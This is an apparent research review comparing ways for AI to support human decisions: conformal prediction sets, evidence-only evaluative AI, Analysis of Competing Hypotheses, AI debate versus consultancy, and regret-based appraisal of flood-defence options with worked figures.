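*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of user, who give a plausible range for r, the chance that a user picks the right answer when it is on the list. One is an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is listed, and the other picks from the list at random. The top-3 lists for objects included the right answer 95% of the time, so the expert would be right 95% of the time and the random guesser about 32%. Depending on the user, the same list could therefore lead to much higher or much lower accuracy than a single recommendation that is right 83% of the time.

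On emotions, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time and would have done better by always accepting the model's first answer. To match the model, they needed to choose the right emotion in 73% of the cases where the set contained it. Even if all their correct answers came from those cases, this rate (r) was at most 64%. The model's first answers were also more accurate than every group's on names, but on objects every group was more accurate than the model, including the people who had no help.

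However, this calculation compares the list with a single recommendation that people always accept. In practice, people reject some recommendations, both rightly and wrongly, so only an experiment with a single-answer group can show which format makes them more accurate.

### A direct comparison with a single answer

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that sets of candidate answers can improve people's accuracy compared with a single answer. But there is little direct evidence. Babbar and colleagues compared the two formats in 2022 with only 15 people in each group, and Cresswell and colleagues object that the study used images hand-picked to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong.

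Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They split 600 people into four equal groups and had each person label 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. People with no AI help were right 41% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw the model's first answer, 64% for those who saw its top ten and 66% for those who saw a conformal set.

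The three formats look almost equal, but this is because large differences cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of images that were easy and hard for the model. They also distorted 12 of the 16 images that each person saw, using heavy blur, snow or frost, so that these images were unlike anything in the calibration data. Accuracy on the distorted images was:

| Distorted images | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
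|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, with larger sets (91 labels on average) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy images, the model's first answer was always right, so extra labels could only distract people. On the hard images, the model's first answer was right for 1 in 20, while the conformal sets contained the right label for 18 in 20. For the hard images with smaller sets, people who saw a single answer did worse than people with no AI, who were right 23.6% of the time.

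Very long lists didn't help much either. For the hard images with larger sets, people with no AI were right 52.2% of the time, about the same as people who saw roughly 91 labels. Set size also mattered for hard images without distortion. When the conformal sets averaged eight labels, people who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw one answer. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, people who saw them were right 53% of the time.

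The overall result therefore depends on the mix of images. On the distorted images, people were about 19 points more accurate with conformal sets than with one answer when the image was hard, and 10 points less accurate when it was easy. Sets would improve overall accuracy if more than about a third of the images were hard, and in this experiment half were. On ordinary images, the model's first answer was right 82.5% of the time. Where the model performs that well, hard cases would be less common and people might well be more accurate with a single answer.

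Two features of the experiment make the result harder to generalise. People who saw one or ten answers also saw the model's confidence in each, while people with conformal sets did not, so the formats differed in more than length. The coverage guarantee also did not apply to the distorted images, because they were not exchangeable with the calibration images. The sets still kept high coverage by growing much longer, but Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether large sets would help if their coverage dropped.

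On the experiment's undistorted images, 95% of people with ten answers and 90% of people with conformal sets chose all their answers from the list, but only 39% of people with a single answer accepted it every time. The single-answer group was also the most likely to explore the map of all 1,000 labels for a better match. In contrast, the airline pilots in Layton and colleagues' first flight explored fewer routes when the computer generated one. A wrong single answer may be easy to spot when the image is beside it, whereas a list of ten can look complete even when the correct label is missing.

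### Forbidding answers outside the list

In both of these experiments, people could ignore the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the conformal set, with a lenient one, in which they could also click "Other" and pick any category. The 2,751 participants sorted images into 16 categories. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8%.

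People were more accurate with the strict version at every error rate in the range where the system performed competitively. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. When people could answer from outside the list, they found a right answer that was missing from it less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed.

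That comparison doesn't fully explain the result, because people can also pick a wrong answer from within the list, and the strict version doesn't prevent this. The result depends on how often people leave a list from which they would have picked correctly. Suppose people use 1,000 lists with 95% coverage, so 50 lists omit the right answer. If people find the answer themselves in 40% of those cases, being free to leave the list gains them 20 correct answers. But if they also leave 3% of the other 950 lists when they would have picked correctly from them, they lose 28 or 29. Leaving just over 2% of those lists in this way would cancel the gain.

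The case for restricting people to the listed answers weakens as coverage falls. At 80% coverage, with the same habits, people would gain 80 correct answers by going outside lists that omit the right answer and lose only 24 by going outside lists that include it. The case is also weaker when users have information the model lacks. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested members of the public on everyday images, but a doctor who has examined the patient may correctly diagnose far more than 40% of the cases where the list omits the right answer. A strict system would stop that doctor from entering a diagnosis they know to be right, and would also reduce their autonomy.

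Designers of a strict system also have to choose its error rate, which is how often the list omits the right answer. Lowering the error rate makes the lists longer and the choice harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find the best error rate by testing different ones on real users. To speed this up, they assume that anyone who picks correctly from a long list would also pick correctly from a shorter one that still contains the right answer. They can then infer from each response what would have happened at many other error rates. They could not test this assumption for individuals, but on average people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

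Even with the best error rate, the list may not be the best one for a particular person. De Toni and colleagues show this with an example that can be applied to the levee inspectors. Suppose a damp patch has a 40% chance of being seepage, a 35% chance of being a leaking pipe and a 25% chance of being a burrow. The engineer never confuses pipes with burrows, but mistakes either of them for seepage 40% of the time. When seepage is the true cause, the engineer picks one of the three at random.

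The usual conformal methods add causes in order of probability, so the possible lists are seepage alone, seepage and pipe, or all three. Of these, the engineer does best with all three, and is right 49% of the time. A list of only the pipe and the burrow leaves out the most likely cause but raises accuracy to 60%, because the engineer can always tell those two apart.

This improves average accuracy, but the engineer would now miss every case of seepage. If seepage is what makes levees fail, the town would be much safer with the less accurate engineer. Any system that chooses lists purely to maximise accuracy can introduce dangerous errors like this without anyone noticing.

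### Narrowing the choice of actions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to actions. In the study, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player chose one burning tile to put out while the fire spread from the others. An AI agent trained on the game scored each burning tile, and the system blocked tiles that scored too far below the best one. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled the cutoff. At 1, players could choose any burning tile, just as they could without help. At 0, they had little choice but to take the agent's top-ranked action.

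With the best setting, about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the agent alone. Scores depended on how many tiles caught fire, with later losses counting slightly less. So for every 10 tiles that unaided players lost, the agent lost about 7.2 and players with the shortlist lost about 7.0. Nearly all of the improvement came from the agent's skill, and the rest came from the players' own judgement.

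No group received a single recommendation that it could decline. The experiment therefore shows that choosing from a shortlist can be slightly better than always obeying the AI, but not that it is better than taking advice of that kind. The researchers also chose the best setting using the same games they used to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit somewhat, although several other settings also beat the agent.

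The result is still useful for designing systems for real emergencies. Letting people choose among actions that the agent rated as nearly equal avoided most of the harm they could do and kept some of the benefit of involving them. This held even though the agent played much better than people did, so one might have expected their involvement only to make things worse. But the game gave every tile the same value, while a fire chief has to weigh homes against forest and the safety of crews against both.

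### What is the right way to use a set?

Hullman and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody has defined the best way to use a conformal set. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 30% chance of melanoma, and how bad each mistake would be, can use decision theory to choose what to do. But a set that lists melanoma and psoriasis doesn't show which is more likely. The list for the levee photograph had the same problem, because it included seepage and a burrow but didn't show that the model gave seepage nearly twice the probability.

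Sensible people could use the same set of candidate answers in different ways. Suppose three doctors initially give eczema a probability of 1/2, psoriasis 1/3 and melanoma 1/6. The AI then shows them a set with 95% coverage that contains psoriasis and melanoma. One doctor might split the 95% between those two in the original 2:1 ratio, which gives psoriasis 63%, melanoma 32% and eczema 5%. Another might treat the two listed conditions as equally likely and disregard eczema. A third, more cautious doctor might ignore the probabilities and plan for melanoma, the worst condition on the list.

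Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the cautious doctor's approach is best for people who want to limit their worst losses and know only the set and its coverage. This may suit some medical decisions, but there is no equivalent rule for someone who wants the best result on average. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiment used their sets in different ways. Some looked at the image first, then checked whether their answer was on the list, while others started from the list and looked for the best match.

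One remedy is to show the probabilities as well. According to Hullman and colleagues, accurate probabilities would be the most useful information for a person who knows nothing that the model doesn't. But modern neural networks often give unreliable probabilities, which is one reason researchers turned to conformal sets. Doctors may also know things about a patient that the model does not, in which case even accurate probabilities could mislead them.

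Sets may still be useful despite this objection. As Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, people may not make ideal use of probabilities either. But the objection makes the experimental results harder to apply elsewhere, because a set that helped people who used it to check their own answer might not help people who picked from it at random. Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers test which strategies people follow, instead of only trying different coverage levels to see which gives the highest accuracy.

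### Several answers from a chatbot

Chatbots can produce lists of answers without any calibration, because the same question can get a different reply each time. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, studied how well people understand information from several AI-written passages that may contain errors and contradict each other. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The benefit was greatest for people who read two passages.

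One possible explanation is that a contradiction forces readers to work out which passage is right, while a single fluent passage gives them no reason to check. However, *One vs. Many* measured comprehension, and people who understand a topic better do not always make better decisions about it.

Matching answers also carry a risk, because a reader could easily take them as confirmation. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times out of ten, two separate replies will match and both be wrong 81% of the time. A conformal set has known coverage, at least on average, because someone has checked the method against cases with confirmed answers, whereas two or three chatbot replies come with no such check.

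*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined contradictions within a single reply. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers, some right and some wrong, from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

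This fits the idea that visible contradictions make people more careful, but the evidence is limited. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The researchers had not added these deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways that made people doubt the answer. Each person also saw only one reply per question, so the experiment did not test whether two conflicting replies side by side would also protect people from a wrong answer.

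## Does evidence for and against each answer work better than advice?

A prediction set shows which answers are plausible but not why. An engineer who sees "seepage, burrow" on the screen still has to work out which it is. Evidence-only support would show the evidence for and against whichever cause the engineer suspects. The theory behind this is well developed, but experiments on it have had conflicting results.

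### Miller's case against recommendations

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes the best-known argument for it, using two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller put the choice to an audience, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. (What people prefer in a lecture theatre may not be what they use at work, and Miller expects many to avoid the extra effort.)

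The early designers of decision support assumed that people would consider a recommendation and follow it if it was sound. Instead, many people ignored recommendations or followed them blindly. Designers then added explanations, but in several experiments people paid them little attention. Miller blames two features of this "recommend and defend" approach. First, the system chooses which option to discuss, which takes control away from the person. Second, as Koon also objects, the system explains its own output when a doctor wants to know what is causing a patient's symptoms. Even an explanation of why the AI chose A over B gives only reasons for A and against B, so a doctor who suspects B learns nothing in its favour.

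Evidence-only support should suit the way experts already think. Miller draws on research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, in which experts use intuition to reach a few likely explanations and then test them one by one. In Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that lets people choose the explanation they favour and shows them the evidence against it would encourage this approach.

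Miller sketches such a tool for skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without indicating which is most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

Miller still favours recommendations when the stakes are low, time is short, or an organisation has to make decisions at scale. Evidence suits decisions that are infrequent and fairly important, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The town's choice of flood defences meets all these conditions. But Miller concedes that evidence-only support does not help people work out what matters to those affected by a decision, which is much of what the councillors disagree about.

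Miller also raises the objection that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller predicts that they will read it because they will have more control and a process that comes naturally to them. Researchers can test this prediction.

### How weight of evidence works

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system. They used weight of evidence, a measure that shows how strongly a fact e supports a hypothesis h:

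weight of evidence = log[P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and has a positive logarithm, while a ratio below 1 counts against it and has a negative logarithm. Under Bayes' rule, adding the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

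Suppose an inspector finds a damp patch beside the levee, and the only possible causes are seepage and a leaking water pipe. In the past, one patch in five was seepage, so the prior odds of seepage are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The inspector has two facts. The patch grew as the river rose, which is six times as likely with seepage as with a leaking pipe. A water main runs beside the patch, which is half as likely with seepage. The new odds are

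0.25 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. In natural logarithms, the same sum is −1.39 + 1.79 − 0.69 = −0.29, the logarithm of 0.75.

On an evidence-only screen, the inspector would select a cause and see one of these columns:

| | Seepage selected | Leaking pipe selected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch grew as the river rose | For (+1.79) | Against (−1.79) |
| Water main beside the patch | Against (−0.69) | For (+0.69) |

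The columns mirror each other because there are only two causes. With three or more, a fact can support several causes at once.

The weights for seepage add up to +1.10, so an inspector who went by the evidence alone would choose seepage. But a leaking pipe is the more likely cause, at 57%, because leaking pipes are much more common. A screen that shows evidence without the prior odds can therefore mislead even a careful reader. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model on equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses, but levee faults and skin diseases are not all equally common.

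When the causes are equally common, the cause with the highest total evidence is also the one the model predicts. People who add up the evidence on the screen can therefore work out the recommendation, even though it isn't shown.

Simple addition also assumes that the facts are independent once the cause is known. Suppose the screen also listed "patch grew after heavy rain" with a ratio of 6, but the river rises only after heavy rain. The second fact would add no information, yet counting it would raise the odds of seepage from 0.75 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. Le and colleagues' model assumes this independence for house features such as age and construction quality, which often go together.

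Le and colleagues suggest that users should correct for some of this by deciding for themselves how much each item of evidence matters. A doctor could then ignore dense hair in a photograph of a mole, even if the model gives it a high weight.

### An experiment that favoured evidence

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online to judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw that evidence but not the prediction. The third, the evidence-only group, could see the weight of evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

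| | Recommendation with evidence | Explanation without the answer | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Total time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evidence-only group had a significantly better Brier score than either other group. It over-relied on the model much less than the recommendation group did, and under-relied slightly more. The groups did not differ significantly in time.

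Le and colleagues describe the better Brier score as higher decision accuracy, but the score also depends on confidence. In this study, it is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. People can improve their score by being less confident in their wrong answers, without getting more answers right. Someone who was 50% confident in every answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three groups' scores.

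The reliance figures are a better guide to accuracy. When the model was right, 82% of answers in the recommendation group were right, compared with 76% in the evidence-only group. When the model was wrong, at most 26% of answers in the recommendation group and at most 47% in the evidence-only group were right, because the rest followed its mistake. Across all 12 houses, accuracy was therefore at most 54% with a recommendation and at most 61% with evidence alone.

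This advantage depends on how often the model was wrong. With evidence, people gave about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 houses where the model was right, and up to 21 more per 100 where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, evidence would produce more correct answers only when the model was wrong on more than about 24% of houses. Le and colleagues' model was wrong on half the houses by design, which greatly favoured any format that made people less likely to follow it.

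### An experiment that found no benefit

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers, from a pool of 20, earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age, education and whether the person smoked. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right about 15 of the 20 strangers. To imitate a decision with higher stakes, Kornowicz set only four tasks and offered a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

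| What people saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz designed the last group to follow Miller's framework by letting people choose whether to see the evidence for and against. This group had the worst average score, but the differences between the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154). All three groups with evidence took longer than the groups without it but did not report a significantly higher mental workload.

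The non-significant result does not show that the formats are equally good, because with only four tasks per person, scores varied widely within each group and the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Le and colleagues found. However, the group with buttons scored 0.057 worse than the group with only a recommendation. That gap is about three standard errors, by a rough calculation from the averages and spreads, which is hard to attribute entirely to chance even though it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. The data do not support the idea that buttons helped, and they give some reason to worry that buttons did harm.

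### Task, interface or effort?

Part of the conflict disappears if we compare similar groups. Le and colleagues compared a recommendation accompanied by evidence with evidence alone. The nearest equivalents in Kornowicz's experiment scored 0.201 and 0.185, so evidence alone was slightly ahead there too, though the difference could be due to chance. The recommendation without evidence did best in Kornowicz's experiment, but Le and colleagues didn't test that format. They also had no group without AI, so their experiment can't show whether any of the three displays was better than no AI support.

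The accuracy of the two models may explain much of the rest. Kornowicz's model misjudged 25% of the strangers. By Le and colleagues' figures, the benefit of evidence would disappear at an error rate of 24%, which is very close. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but with a model that accurate, one would expect little or no difference between evidence and advice.

The interfaces also differed. Le and colleagues showed some of their evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz's last group had to ask for it. Only 63% of that group opened both kinds of evidence for every stranger. Kornowicz also added written descriptions, because people in a pretest struggled with bar charts like the ones Le and colleagues used. The descriptions should have made the evidence easier to use, so they are unlikely to explain the worse result.

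Kornowicz suspects a lack of effort, but the extra 10 to 16 seconds suggest that people did read the evidence. They studied the strangers less, however. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the strangers, compared with 1.6 in the group with buttons. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, 95 people explained their answers in writing. Those with evidence for all three prices relied more on the evidence and less on their own reading of the house. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price although the true price was high, and everyone chose medium.

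So people can over-rely on evidence much as they over-rely on advice. This is a problem for Miller's argument, which assumes that people without a recommendation to follow will think about the case. They may instead think about the evidence display, which comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation. This would matter a great deal for the levee inspector if the system had left something out, such as a crack that the camera missed.

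Older experiments had mixed results. In Kornowicz's summary, highlighting the important words in a text slightly improved people's judgements in one study, and adding a recommendation improved them further. A follow-up found that highlights helped but recommendations added nothing. In a third study, with an AI less accurate than its users, neither helped. Evidence did not significantly improve accuracy in Benk and Miller's word puzzle either.

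### Do people learn more without the answer?

Evidence might also make people better at later decisions. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on nutrition choices. In the first, people who saw a recommendation and an explanation chose better than people without help, but learned nothing they could use later. In the second, people made their own choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation, with the same result. In the third, people saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better choices and also learned about nutrition. Gajos and Mamykina think this was because people had to engage with the explanation to benefit from it.

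Le and colleagues tested something similar with their second group, and the result was much worse. This group saw the evidence for one price without being told the price, and missed the correct answer on 41% of the houses that the model got right. Le and colleagues suggest that the link between explanation and answer was easier to see in the nutrition task. It is easier to infer an answer from an explanation that a meal is high in fibre than from a bar chart supporting an unnamed price. Leaving out the answer may help people learn only if they can work it out from the explanation.

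Learning from the evidence is also more useful for frequent decisions, whereas Miller advises keeping evidence-only support for infrequent ones. A levee inspector who examines hundreds of damp patches a year can apply what they learn far more often than a council that chooses a flood defence once in 40 years. But the inspector is also the person most likely to find the extra reading tiresome.

### Evidence in clinics

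Doctors are closer than online volunteers to the users Miller had in mind, but the recent clinical work is mostly small and observational. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician had a different AI display for each of three patients and none for the fourth. Between them, the displays included unusual features of the case, predicted risks, what other clinicians had done, and recommended plans.

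Pointing out an unusual feature sometimes led physicians to look more closely. For one patient, the AI flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had shown none. Four of the five physicians who saw this checked the other signs of heart function to resolve the contradiction. They concluded that the patient could safely receive more fluid, the opposite of what the warning seemed to imply. None of the six physicians who had no AI for this patient gave more than a litre of fluid. Displaying the patient's typical features did not noticeably influence anyone.

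Seeing information about a treatment could make physicians more likely to choose it, even without a recommendation. All the displays for another patient mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, but not all recommended them. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Of the six physicians without AI, one considered giving them. Some physicians also abandoned a plan when they saw that few of their colleagues had chosen it. Experts disagree about the right treatment for such patients, so it is unknown whether any of this improved care.

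Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian hospital for 18 months as it developed an AI system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*). The developers had expected clinicians to want technical explanations. But when the system gave one infant a 1% risk, a clinician who had slight concerns asked to see what in the video the prediction was based on. The team then built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the high-risk parts and judge for themselves.

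The clinicians thought the eighth of nine infants had a low risk of cerebral palsy, but the system put the risk at 76%. One clinician asked herself what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. Miller hopes people will use evidence this way, but the system also gave an overall risk score, so it did not provide evidence alone. The clinicians had made their own judgement before they saw the score, and they could check the graph against something they were trained to read. Either of these conditions may matter more than whether the system shows a conclusion. The study involved only three clinicians and could not measure whether their decisions improved.

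Other designers have tried to give doctors more control over the evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer in which the AI first lists the features it found in an image. If the doctor corrects one of them, the system updates its list of possible diagnoses and may add melanoma. This addresses misleading evidence, provided the doctor notices the mistake. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that marks each feature on the image and shows five similar examples from its training data. They tested how accurately the underlying models classified lesions, but not whether the tool helped doctors.

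Patients may also prefer that AI not suggest a diagnosis. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, potential patients read about a doctor who used AI while making a decision. They trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had only supplied analyses or visualisations. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. Trust is a poor guide to which decision is better, but a hospital that wants patients to accept its use of AI has some reason not to show doctors a suggested diagnosis.

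### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies taught a paper version of this idea long before Miller proposed it for AI. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the US Central Intelligence Agency, an analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side. The analyst then works across each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks highest. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from picking a favourite and collecting support for it.

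The method discards some information. Applied to the damp patch, it would favour seepage, because the strongest evidence against any cause is that the patch grew as the river rose, which counts against a leaking pipe. A leaking pipe is still the likelier cause, but the table leaves out how common each cause is unless the analyst thinks to enter it as evidence.

Controlled tests have been disappointing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts worked much better, cutting the error by 61%.

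A companion paper by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour one hypothesis was mixed. An AI system could fill in the table without skipping steps, but people would still find it hard to combine many separate pieces of evidence into a sound probability, even when the pieces are neatly laid out. A calculation does that part better, but showing people its result is very like giving them a recommendation.

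### Two advocates or one

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose that evidence-only systems use computational argumentation, which covers methods for representing which claims support or attack which others. People could then challenge a particular step in an argument, and several AI models with different sources could deliberate over the same hypotheses. This is a position paper and contains no experiment.

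AI safety researchers have tested a simpler arrangement called debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one system argues for a single answer that may be wrong. They are mainly interested in how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do, but their experiments also compare hearing both sides of a case with hearing only one.

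The early results favoured debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read, using short quotations and arguments from advocates who had read them. With human advocates, the judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% for judges who heard no arguments.

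Judges in these experiments had no stake in the answer and no prior view of the story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose subjects people already had opinions about, including Covid-19 and climate change. Debate between AI systems still beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the subject. The gains on Covid-19 were larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

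Consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment was less reliable than most advice people receive, however, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agreed would have been right 50% of the time. If a system gave its honest best answer and was right 90% of the time, people who simply accepted it would beat the 84% accuracy achieved with debate. Debate is therefore most promising where nobody can tell how far to trust the adviser, and less promising where the adviser has a long and well-checked record.

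Debate also needs a question with a right answer, and the town's choice between a flood wall and relocation only partly has one. If two AI systems argued the two sides before the council, the councillors might well be better informed, but no later discovery could show how much the old quarter was worth keeping.

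## How are options produced so that their trade-offs and assumptions can be compared?

The best flood defence, unlike the cause of a damp patch, depends partly on what people value. The councillors can use evidence to work out what each plan would cost and whom it would protect, but they still have to decide how much the old quarter matters compared with money, and how much risk the town should take.

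A system that recommends one plan needs a weight for each goal and a probability for each uncertain event. If the council doesn't supply them, they come from the developers' settings or the model's training. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a useful answer often requires a selection, and that selecting often requires a preference. Even calling two options "equally good" may be unsupported. The paper suggests that a language model answer directly only when the question contains enough information to settle the matter, and otherwise ask for the missing criterion, give conditional answers, or recommend something and state its assumptions.

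*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how language models trade money against inconvenience in everyday requests, such as taking a longer route for a reward, and found that they sometimes behave unexpectedly. It suggests that assistants could show people alternatives or ask a short follow-up question.

### The flood defences in numbers

The town lies on a tidal stretch of the river, so its flood risk depends partly on how far the sea rises. Suppose these are the costs of each plan in millions of pounds, counting building work, flood damage and government grants. (Relocation costs the town less if the sea rises a lot, because larger grants would then be available.)

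| | Low sea-level rise | High sea-level rise |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 40 | 100 |
| Wetlands | 55 | 70 |
| Relocation | 75 | 62 |

If p is the probability of a high rise, the expected costs are

wall = 40(1 − p) + 100p = 40 + 60p

wetlands = 55(1 − p) + 70p = 55 + 15p

relocation = 75(1 − p) + 62p = 75 − 13p

The wall and the wetlands cost the same when 40 + 60p = 55 + 15p, which gives p = 1/3. The wetlands and relocation cost the same when 55 + 15p = 75 − 13p, which gives p = 20/28, or about 0.71. The wall is therefore cheapest if p is below 1/3, the wetlands if p is between 1/3 and about 0.71, and relocation if p is higher.

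A system that minimises expected cost would recommend the wall at p = 0.3, where the wall costs 58 and the wetlands 59.5, but the wetlands at p = 0.4, where the wall costs 64 and the wetlands 61. Competent hydrologists could easily disagree about which value of p is right, but councillors who see only "Build the flood wall" can't tell that the advice depends on p.

The weights given to different goals can matter just as much. At p = 0.8, relocation costs £64.6 million and the wetlands £67 million, so relocation is £2.4 million cheaper. These figures leave out the value of keeping the old quarter inhabited. If that is worth more than £2.4 million to the town, the wetlands are the better plan. A system that compares only these costs in effect sets that value to zero, and the calculation doesn't show the councillors this assumption.

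Expected cost also doesn't show how much the actual cost could vary. At p = 0.5, the wall has an expected cost of 70, the same as a plan that is certain to cost 70. A town that would go bankrupt if it had to pay 100 should not treat the two plans as equal.

### Choosing without a probability

If the councillors don't trust any estimate of p, they can compare the plans by regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) defines regret as the difference between the best result possible under the true conditions and the result of the decision taken. If the sea rises a little, the wall is the best plan at 40, so the regret is 15 for the wetlands and 35 for relocation. If it rises a lot, relocation is the best plan at 62, so the regret is 38 for the wall and 8 for the wetlands. The maximum regret is 38 for the wall, 15 for the wetlands and 35 for relocation.

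The min-max regret rule picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which is the wetlands. An older rule, max-min, compares plans only by their worst outcomes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes max-min's choices as often too conservative, but here the rule also picks the wetlands.

The regret rule ignores probabilities, so it would select the wetlands even if a high rise had only a 1% chance, when the wall would almost certainly be cheaper. Adding an option can also change which of the existing options the rule selects. Suppose an engineer proposes a tidal barrier that would cost the town 90 if the rise is low but only 30 if it is high, because the government would then pay for most of it. The maximum regrets become 70 for the wall, 40 for the wetlands, 35 for relocation and 50 for the barrier. The rule now selects relocation instead of the wetlands, although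 neither option has changed and the barrier ranks third.

An option appraisal would not have to settle on one rule. It could show the councillors this:

| | Cost if rise is low | Cost if rise is high | Cheapest if p is | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 40 | 100 | Below 0.33 | 38 |
| Wetlands | 55 | 70 | 0.33 to 0.71 | 15 |
| Relocation | 75 | 62 | Above 0.71 | 35 |

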